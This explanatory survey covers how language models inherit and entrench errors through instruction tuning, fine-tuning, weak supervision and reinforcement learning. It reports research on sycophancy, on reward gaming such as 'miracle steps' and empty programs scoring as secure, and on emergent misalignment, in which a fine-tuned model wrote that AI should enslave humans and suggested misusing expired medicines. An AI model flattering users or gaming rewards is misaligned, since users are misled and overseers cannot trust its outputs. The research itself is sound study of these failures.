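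One such bias is the certainty effect. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the first. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, they tend to take the certain money, although both probabilities have simply been multiplied by four. Another bias is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. It scores each bias as the share of answers that fit the bias when its trigger is present, minus the share when the trigger is absent. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible human-like bias.

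| Models compared | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and text-davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

The pretrained models' low scores don't prove that they reasoned well, because a model that answered at random would also score about 0. Tuning may have created the biases, or it may have made the models good enough at the task to show biases they had already learned.

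In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the instruction data of two models to find out where the biases come from. OLMo-7B's original instruction data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They tuned each pretrained model on each collection three times, changing only the random seed, which gave them 12 models. They then measured 32 biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%.

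Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did, and some biases were strong with one seed but almost absent with another. Averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated moderately with those of the original developers' tuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers grouped the models by pretrained model, by instruction data and at random, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 for pretrained model, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned showed the same pattern.

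The paper concludes that biases come mainly from pretraining, but even 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same pretrained base were on average only 11% closer to each other than models with different bases, so much of the variation followed neither factor. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, not just in training text. The researchers tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and may have limited how much the new data could change. The Llama 2 and Mistral versions don't have the LoRA limitation because their developers tuned all the parameters.

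The two studies are compatible if instruction tuning brings out biases while pretraining largely determines which ones appear and in what direction. After tuning, T5 showed a human-like certainty effect, while OLMo showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. When the tuning data were swapped, most models kept the direction of their pretrained base. But the Tulu-2 and Flan datasets weren't designed to remove these biases, so the experiment doesn't show that examples aimed at a bias would fail to correct it.

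### Replacing or removing an outdated function

Deprecated functions are well suited to targeted fine-tuning because their maintainers have usually named the right replacement. Lin and colleagues tested ten ways of editing what three small coding models knew about these functions. They kept only cases in which the model wrote the deprecated function in all three attempts at temperature 0, then trained it to write the replacement.

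They also checked the edited model on a reworded version of the same code, on different code that had led to the same outdated function, and on unrelated code, where its output should not change. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The last row shows the simple repair from Wang and colleagues' study of library changes, which swaps the name during generation without changing the model.

| Method | New function in the edited case | In reworded code | In different code | Unrelated output unchanged |
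|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (stores edits in a separate memory) | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA (adjusts all layers) | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L (adjusts selected layers) | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Name swap | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

GRACE fixed almost every case it had stored but almost no others. AdaLoRA's corrections generalized much better to other cases, but it also changed half of the unrelated output. Lin and colleagues designed AdaLoRA-L to reduce this damage by not changing the layers that matter for all functions.

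They recommend AdaLoRA-L over the name swap when the rest of the line matters, since a new function may need different inputs. AdaLoRA-L got the entire line right in 63.9% of the edited cases, compared with 22.8% for the name swap, but the model had just trained on those lines. In different code, AdaLoRA-L got 21.4% of lines right and the name swap got 22.8%, so editing gave no advantage there.

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, object that a gap in a program can have many good completions, so training should not force a single replacement. They tested eight unlearning methods, which make the old function less likely without specifying what to write instead. The best overall, gradient difference, trains on the model's own completions. It raises the cross-entropy of those that contain the old function while lowering that of acceptable ones,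 which preserves the model's other behavior.

The researchers sampled five completions for each piece of code and kept the cases in which the old function appeared at least once. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, including a general programming test, HumanEval:

| Method | Old function | Old function in unseen code | New function | Programming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.9% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
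| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 13.1% | 12.9% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Random-label fine-tuning | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L editing | 0.8% | 0.7% | 88.0% | 4.3% |

Random-label fine-tuning almost eliminated the old function but left the model barely able to program. Gradient difference removed most of the error, also worked on unseen code, and barely changed the programming test score. But the new function still appeared in only about a third of completions, and in 15–20% for the other two models. The remaining completions used other functions or none, and a program that avoids a deprecated function may still not work.

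AdaLoRA-L collapsed on the programming test, but its developers' own study found fairly mild side effects. Lin and colleagues seem to have measured one edit at a time, while Liu and colleagues describe editing on a large scale. Small side effects can add up when hundreds of functions need correcting.

Unlearning was also considerably harder for functions that maintainers had deprecated after the model's training cutoff. The training text would contain many uses of the old function and few or no warnings against it, so the model has learned less about alternatives.

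### Teaching current cancer guidance

Zeng and colleagues' ChronoEvo test gave models the new medical recommendation in the prompt. Huang, Quan and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B on new recommendations in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026). They took current recommendations from US cancer guidelines and asked the model whether each was correct. When it rejected one, they recorded its alternative answer and built training exercises that contrasted that answer with the recommendation.

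The most successful exercises presented several patient cases with a shared list of options, so the model had to match each patient to the right recommendation and reject options that suited other patients. On 1,992 new cancer-staging cases, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. Three other formats built from the same material reached 61.5% to 62.7%.

This training also preserved general medical ability better than the alternatives. The model's score on HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots, rose slightly from 0.247 to 0.263. One editing method did almost as well on staging, at 63.8%, but cut the HealthBench score to 0.099. Looking up guidance for each question raised staging accuracy to only about 60% and lowered the HealthBench score below 0.2.

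It is less clear how much of the gain came from correcting outdated knowledge. The model's preferred answers did not have to come from an older guideline, so some may have been ordinary mistakes. Accuracy also rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on questions about a liver cancer guideline that had not changed, which suggests that the exercises improved the model's reasoning about cancer in general.

Less agreement with an outdated answer key is not a reliable sign of more current knowledge. On a set of lung cancer questions with a largely outdated key, the model agreed with the key less often after training (23.2%, down from 32.7%), and it also did better on current lung cancer cases (58.4%, up from 44.8%). But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the old key more than 80% of the time and still beat the untrained Qwen3-4B on the current staging cases overall.

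### Can a model learn from corrected mistakes?

Training text could also include deliberate mistakes, as long as a correction follows each one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Physics of Language Models* with artificial school-level mathematics problems. Each solution step calculates one quantity, and models most often go wrong by starting on a quantity before they have the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted such false starts at random, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

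Researchers pretrained models from scratch on the same amount of text with and without false starts, so the models trained on mistakes saw fewer problems. On one set of problems harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% without false starts to 94% when each step had a 50% chance of one. The researchers did not need to exclude the mistakes from the training loss.

A model that imitates examples containing false starts does not simply learn to make more of them. When the rate of false starts in the examples was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a right step was still four times as likely as a wrong one. Even at 50%, the mistakes were independent and spread thinly over many different wrong steps, so sampling at a low temperature would still favour the right ones.

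The same material worked much less well in fine-tuning. When Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on the corrected mistakes with LoRA, accuracy did not improve significantly and sometimes fell. Training all the parameters worked, but it used as much text as the original pretraining. Teaching the model to detect mistakes was far easier, and a very small adjustment let it identify them with 99% accuracy. Even so, letting the model go back and try again whenever it detected a mistake raised accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on the hardest problems.

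In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit in fine-tuning. They trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. One in five solutions contained errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points in multiplication. In sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

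The models had learned to catch the inserted errors but usually not their own. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of errors of the kind made by a model trained on clean solutions. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of errors of that second kind but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong step.

The inserted errors were realistic. In multiplication, at least 95% of the models' own errors appeared among 10,000 random samples from the program that generated the inserted ones. But the inserted errors occurred in different places from the models' own. An inserted error interrupts a calculation that the model would probably have got right, so it stands out. When a model makes its own error, the wrong number is the one it assigns the highest probability, and it may well get the same number when it checks.

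This may also explain part of the difference from Ye and colleagues' result. A model that has started on the wrong quantity can switch to another, but to fix a wrong sum it must repeat the calculation that went wrong. The amount of training probably matters too, since Ye and colleagues' own attempt at light fine-tuning failed. No experiment has varied these factors separately.

An inherited error should behave like a model's own mistakes, because the model has learned it as the natural thing to write. Practice correcting random mistakes would then do little to remove it. The work on deprecated functions and cancer guidance avoided this problem by training on cases where the model had preferred the wrong answer.

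### A student can inherit its supervisor's errors

When developers can't get correct examples, they may have to use labels from a weaker model or from people who know less than the developers would like. Burns and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by fine-tuning strong pretrained models (the students) on the answers of weaker ones (the supervisors). They measured the performance gap between the supervisor and the same strong model trained on correct answers, then how much of that gap the student closed. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 70%, and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has closed half the gap.

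*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that a GPT-4-level model supervised by a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the gap between its supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. The student therefore did not copy all its supervisor's errors. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that such students still do worse than models trained on correct answers.

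Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show which errors a student keeps in a simplified case, where the student is a linear model and the loss is the squared error. Split the supervisor's error into a part e₁ that the student is able to represent and a part e₂ that it is not. Then

supervisor's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = ‖e₁‖² + A,

where ‖·‖² is the mean square and A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits e₁ in full and loses e₂, so it beats its supervisor only if ‖e₂‖² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on which part contains the large error.

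This result suggests that shared errors are especially easy to pass on. If a supervisor multiplies every Black patient's eGFR by 1.159, a student that can learn the rest of the equation can easily learn this rule too. The student is more likely to lose random slips, as Krestnikov's models did. However, large language models are not linear, and with enough training they can also memorise random errors.

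The length of training therefore matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that students may succeed because researchers stop training them before they have fully absorbed the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise advises against training too long on weak labels. *Trust Functions* instead uses a model's internal activity to judge which labels are right. This could help with confident mistakes, which do the most damage when the student is later used on unfamiliar kinds of data.

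### Flawed examples can spoil unrelated answers

Fine-tuning on flawed examples can also cause harmful behavior unrelated to the errors in them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines that could make them feel woozy, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful or hostile answers was about 50%.

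Other kinds of flawed examples have similar effects. Betley and colleagues report that other researchers got such answers in up to 40% of cases after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intention the examples imply. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a program without saying so appears to wish its user harm, and a model that learns to imitate that assistant may behave like it elsewhere. When the user in the examples asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class about security, the model did not become hostile in other conversations. Training on secure code did not make it hostile either. Karvonen's chess network similarly played worse after random moves that looked like a beginner's, but fine-tuning makes the change last beyond a single context.

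Later research offers some support for this account. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that found "misaligned persona" features, patterns in a model's internal activity that predict the bad behaviour and can be used to control it. A geometric explanation, which could also be right, is that strengthening one feature may also strengthen its neighbours because a network stores many features in overlapping form.

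*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the behaviour to the erosion of earlier safety training. That can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also produced it in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. Stopping fine-tuning early is not a simple remedy. In their tests with Qwen, the model began learning to write insecure code before its bad behaviour could be distinguished from a control model's, but the two then kept increasing together.

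All 6,000 programs in these experiments were insecure, whereas an ordinary collection of human code mixes good and bad work by people who mostly meant well. The experiments therefore don't show that a few inherited errors in a fine-tuning set would make a model hostile. Betley and colleagues also describe the closest evidence, a study that fine-tuned models on incorrect answers written by people. Those models misbehaved broadly too, but the misbehaviour was strongly correlated with incoherent answers, so the training may have damaged the models more generally.

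## When does reinforcement learning correct an inherited error, and when does it entrench it?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its answers, so it can correct an error that developers know how to detect, even if they have no good examples of the right answer for fine-tuning. It can also strengthen an error that happens to score well.

### How far a reward can move a model

Suppose a model gives answer y to a request with probability p(y) before RL and q(y) afterwards, and the answer earns a score of r(y). Developers commonly maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

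F(q) = Σ q(y) [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))].

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best q, define

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z, and putting this into the first formula gives

F(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/q*(y)).

The last sum measures how far q is from q*. It is never negative and equals zero only when q = q*, so the optimum is q*, which multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

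Only differences in score matter. If one answer scores d points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of exp(d/β). For a model that writes a flawed version of some code 90% of the time and a sound version 10% of the time, the table gives the share of sound versions at the optimum.

| How the score treats the two versions | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
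| Sound version scores 1 point more | 45% | 94% |
| Both score the same | 10% | 10% |
| Flawed version scores 1 point more | 1.5% | 0.07% |

Even a 45% chance of the sound version could leave users no better off, because the flawed version is still more likely and the model would keep writing it every time near temperature 0. With a 1-point advantage, the sound version becomes more likely than the flawed one only if β is below about 0.46.

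When the score comes from raters' choices, a 1-point lead means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, under the standard model of such choices. A flaw can therefore become almost universal even though raters choose against it more than a quarter of the time.

The formula describes where training would end if it could weigh every possible answer. In practice, the model makes a limited number of attempts at each task. GRPO, a widely used RL method, compares the attempts in a group with one another:

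advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an attempt more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it scored above its group's average. If all the attempts contain the same flaw and get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being sound, a group of 16 contains at least one sound attempt 81% of the time. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, only 0.16% of groups do, so a training run with 10,000 such tasks would include only about 16 groups with a sound attempt.

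RL should therefore correct an inherited error under three conditions. The score must favour the sound version over the error, the model must sometimes produce the sound version during training, and the training tasks must include the situation where the error occurs or a similar one.

### A score can be noisy, but not blind

The score doesn't have to be right every time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with an unreliable checker. The outcome depends on

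J = share of good answers accepted − share of bad answers accepted.

If J is positive, bad answers disappear, and noise only slows this. If J is zero, training favors neither good nor bad answers, and if J is negative, bad answers take over. In a test where a small Qwen model trained on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted scores, accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

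The same reasoning applies to each flaw separately. A test suite may catch nearly every crash and still accept 95% of programs with an overflow check and 95% of those without one, so J is zero for the missing check. If the check occasionally rejects an input that a test expects the program to accept, J is slightly negative, and training would gradually remove the check.

A score that ignores a flaw may even make it more common. In Rad and colleagues' main analysis, which leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the good answer that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other good answers. An answer written nine times as often gets nine times as many chances to be reinforced. Flawed and sound programs that pass the same tests get the same score, so a flaw that starts at 90% could drift towards 100%. The penalty works against this drift, since the optimum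 in the table keeps the ratio of flawed to sound programs at nine to one. No study appears to have measured the drift for a known inherited flaw.

### Rewarding secure code

The clearest test of whether a suitable score corrects such errors comes from computer security. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) turned records of real vulnerabilities into 24,000 programming tasks, each likely to provoke a particular kind of flaw, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether a program contained that flaw. A program earned 2 points if the judge did not find the flaw, with further points for staying close in length and structure to what the code-writing model would have produced before training.

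The table shows averages over two security benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The last column gives credit for working code only if it is also secure.

| Training | Secure | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder (fine-tuning on secure code) | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec (training on pairs of flawed and fixed code) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
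| RL with the vulnerability reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
| The same RL without the vulnerability reward | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |

RL without the vulnerability reward barely changed security, as the formula predicts when flawed and sound code get the same score. With the reward, security rose by 6.5 percentage points and the code worked about as well as before. Two other small models showed similar gains.

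The improvement is still modest, since 46% of the programs remained insecure. The judge's errors may be part of the reason. Across four sets of known flaws, it caught 81% of the flawed programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were flawed. If half the programs in those sets were flawed, it accepted about 44% of the sound ones and 19% of the flawed ones, which gives a J of roughly 0.26. By Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model can still learn at that level, but slowly.

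Each task also came with a label for the kind of flaw to look for, an advantage the judge would not have in ordinary use. Last Secure Code Benchmark recommends scoring code by how well it withstands attacks. This would avoid relying on a judge's opinion, but someone would have to write an attack for every task.

### Rewarding the use of changed functions

*ReCode* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied RL to the conflict between supplied documentation and a model's habits, which Ashik and colleagues later measured. Its dataset contained about 2,000 real changes to Python libraries. For each, the model received the old code and a description of the change and had to write the updated code. The score depended on whether the syntax was valid and how closely the code resembled a reference answer.

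The researchers then tested the models on a different kind of task, writing new functions using invented library changes that no model could have seen. The last column gives scores on a general programming test.

| Model and training | Solved with changed functions | General programming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, none | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| RL (GRPO) | 74.6% | 82.3% |
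| RL (DAPO, a variant of GRPO) | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, none | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| RL (GRPO) | 63.6% | 67.7% |
| RL (DAPO) | 63.6% | 68.9% |

RL did better than fine-tuning on the same material and did less damage to general ability. The models seem to have learned to follow the description in the prompt when it conflicts with habit, which would explain why the gain carried over to invented changes. RL did not teach them any particular new function, because the description was always in the prompt. Without the description, a model would probably still write the old function.

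*ReCode* also illustrates the sampling limit. The success rate on new tasks rose by 1.1 points when only an exact match with the reference answer earned a high score, and by 7.4 points when partial resemblance also earned credit. The researchers point out that if none of a group's attempts matches exactly, all the syntactically valid ones score the same and the model gets no guidance. Partial credit lets training start from attempts that are nearly right.

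### Can RL find an answer the model never gives?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL teaches models anything new. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A high pass@1 means a model is reliable, while pass@k for a large k indicates how many problems it can solve at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL version. They conclude that RL makes a model choose among its existing lines of reasoning more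 efficiently and can narrow the range of problems it solves.

Later work on small models found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school problems that a model got wrong at temperature 0 before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its individual attempts succeeded. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that one RL-trained model was 2.1 points ahead of its original on a single attempt but behind it when each had 64 attempts.

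These results make it seem less likely that RL will produce new mathematics, but they are encouraging for correcting inherited errors. Correcting such an error usually requires a model to prefer something it already writes occasionally, and RL is good at strengthening that kind of preference.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. When they counted a solution only if an automated judge also approved the reasoning, the RL version of a 32-billion-parameter model outscored the original at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing by hand. They found valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the original model could solve, and for 23 of the 25 hardest that the RL version could solve. But they checked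 only a handful of competition problems, and guessing may matter more on harder tests.

Other researchers report that RL extends what a model can do, especially when it has to use tools. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that did better with two attempts than it had with sixteen before RL. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Within 64 attempts, the RL-trained agent solved five questions that the original agent missed, and missed one that the original solved.

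Those counts are too small to support firm conclusions. The same agent gained three and lost three on 100 problems in mathematics, a subject the training had left out, which suggests how much such counts can vary by chance. Failing a problem 64 times also doesn't show that a model can't solve it, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts in 53% of such tests.

The model's training before RL also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), when a model had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, RL made it more consistent but did not increase the number of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. When RL began directly from a pretraining checkpoint, it improved both. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can create new skills by combining old ones, and Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe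 defend a similar view in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026).

### How rare is too rare?

Experiments with artificial training text can test the sampling limit more directly, because the researchers know exactly what the text contains. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 steps. RL on problems of this length improved only the models' reliability. RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, also increased the number of problems they could solve within 128 attempts.

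In another experiment, nearly all the pretraining problems had one kind of setting, such as a zoo, and the RL problems were split equally between this setting and a second one. RL did not improve the models' performance in the second setting if that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining text. At 1%, RL improved performance even on problems of 20 steps, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two steps.

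This suggests that RL can reinforce a sound practice even when it is quite uncommon in the training text. The 1% is not a general threshold, because the models had only 100 million parameters and the figure is a share of the pretraining text, which may differ from how often a model produces the sound answer.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show what happens when one of two methods is missing from the fine-tuning data. They made up an arithmetic task with two types of problem, one easier to solve by working forwards and the other by working backwards. They fine-tuned a model on solutions that used either only one method or a random mixture of both, then applied RL with harder problems.

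All three versions started RL with about 80% accuracy on the easier problems. After RL, the version that knew both methods got at least 95% of the harder problems right, because it had learned which method suited which type of problem. The version that knew only the forwards method levelled off at about 60%, and the version that knew only the backwards method at about 50%. The researchers saw no new method emerge.

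Many inherited errors in code resemble the case with two methods. The public code that models learn from contains both safe and unsafe ways to read a settings file, and a reward for secure code could teach a model when to use the safe one. A function released after the training text ends is more like the missing method. So are Kadlec's numbers for the inverse square root, unless the training text includes them. In those cases, developers first have to make the better answer available to the model, for example by putting documentation in the prompt, as *ReCode* does.

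### Errors outside the training tasks

A correction may not carry over to situations that the training left out. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems. After RL on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of problems on those skills, but they almost always failed to combine two skills when a problem required both. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. These results are hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' view that RL combines old skills into new ones, unless this happens only when the training includes tasks that reward combining them.

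*ReCode*'s success with invented library changes shows that a correction can spread when new cases require the same behaviour. A model that has learned to read the supplied documentation can do so for any library. A correction to a specific fact, such as the right number of repetitions for a password hash, is less likely to spread, because training a model to write the right number for one hashing method doesn't teach it the number for another.

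### Full marks for flawed reasoning

A check of the final answer says little about how the model got there. Wen and colleagues prove that GRPO will still tend to favour sound reasoning, provided that it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let a be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, b the chance that flawed reasoning does, c the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the scores. For large groups, the average advantage of sound reasoning is

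(1 − c)(a − b)/σ.

The push towards sound reasoning therefore disappears as b approaches a. Suppose that β is 0.2 and that 10% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. If flawed reasoning is right 30% of the time, the formula for the optimum raises the share of sound reasoning to only 25%, because flawed attempts that reach the right answer also earn full marks. If flawed reasoning is right 80% of the time, the share rises to just 11%. A score based on the reasoning instead of the answer would raise the share to 94%.

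In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined cases where a small Qwen model, trained with RL on final answers alone, reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. They sorted the flaws into six types. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Others included concluding that a rule always holds after testing a few cases, and reaching the right number by coincidence, such as by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

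Teachers will recognise these mistakes, and the model may have learned them from people, but Mang and colleagues did not trace them to any training text. They have better evidence about the origin of "miracle steps", their term for jumps from a confused solution to the right answer. When they had the model give only final answers, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems where its solution had a miracle step and 63% of those where it had other flaws. This suggests that the model often remembered the answer from pretraining and attached it to a failed solution.

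The researchers then trained another copy of the model using a score from 0 to 10 for each whole solution, based on a list of requirements for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked operations from 232 to 113. Mistakes that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed. On a 2024 competition, the share of problems with at least one fully sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

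Both models in this comparison had been through RL. The comparison therefore shows that rewarding only the final answer leaves many of these flaws in place, but not that such rewards make the flaws more common than they were after pretraining. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the requirements and also judged the final solutions, although human checks found no sign that it favoured the new model.

### When the majority sets the reward

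Some developers train models on questions without an answer key. One method has the model answer each question many times and rewards the answers that match the most common one. This turns the vote described earlier, which affects only one reply, into a lasting change in the model.

Suppose that a model makes the same error in 55% of its attempts and is right in the other 45%, and that a vote among the attempts reliably picks the most common answer. If that answer earns a 1-point reward and β = 0.5, the error rises to 90%. An error that started at 45% would fall to 10%. If 40% of attempts are right and four different errors have 15% each, the right answer rises to 83%. Majority rewards should therefore remove independent errors and entrench shared ones, as a low temperature does.

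When a majority vote picks a shared error, it accepts the wrong answer and rejects every right one, so J, in Rad and colleagues' terms, is negative. They cite work in which training on self-generated signals, including majority votes, made models collapse onto a narrow set of outputs. No one seems to have tracked a known inherited error through this kind of training. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more consistent. Consistent errors win more votes, so this training may be more likely to entrench errors in reasoning models.

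### When raters prefer the error

Human raters can also reward an error, particularly one they share. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had a preference model, which predicts raters' choices, compare possible replies to a user who stated one of 266 common misconceptions.

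In 95% of cases, the preference model favoured a reply that agreed with the user over one that only said the user was wrong. Under the standard model of raters' choices, that corresponds to a lead of almost 3 points in the preference model's score. When the truthful reply also explained the mistake, it usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions the preference model still chose the agreeing reply about 45% of the time, and human raters chose it more than a third of the time. The reward for truthful replies was therefore weakest on the misconceptions where raters were least able to recognise the truth.

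Preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that the model they studied was sycophantic before RL began, and that RL increased only some forms of it. A model can learn from ordinary text that people often agree with each other.

Newer cases suggest that the problem has continued. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. GPT-5, released that August, still tried to prove many of the false statements in Petrov and colleagues' test. Yet recent models can find errors in published theorems when asked to check them, so a model that agrees with a user's mistake may well be able to recognise it.

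Preference training can make a model's mistakes more human even if raters don't prefer any particular error. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained with RLHF. They tested subject-verb agreement, judgments of whether sentences sounded acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The RLHF version's answers, including its errors, were significantly more like people's. It also tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

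This fits the idea that human feedback strengthens inherited errors. But, as with Itzhak and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, the training may only have made GPT-3 good enough at the tasks to show errors it had already learned. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show that raters preferred the answers containing those errors.

### Errors that RL strengthens and errors it creates

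An error that becomes more common during RL was inherited if people often make it and the pretrained model already made it. If it was rare in both human text and the pretrained model's output, the reward in effect created it. Under the formula, RL cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, but a high enough score can make a very rare answer common.

In the work on secure code, a score for security alone would reward a model for writing nothing, because an empty program has no vulnerabilities. The model would not have learned this from programmers, who rarely hand in empty files. Wu, Du and colleagues added the points for length and structure to prevent this kind of result. When they removed the points for structure, security rose by 2 percentage points, but the score for working code fell by 5.6.

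The words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", are a less certain case. People write "delve" too, but much less often than ChatGPT did. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward compared versions of Meta's Llama model to find words that became more common after training on human feedback. When they asked people to choose between versions of a text, people tended to prefer those that contained such words. Over many comparisons, a slight preference like this could train a model to overuse an uncommon word.

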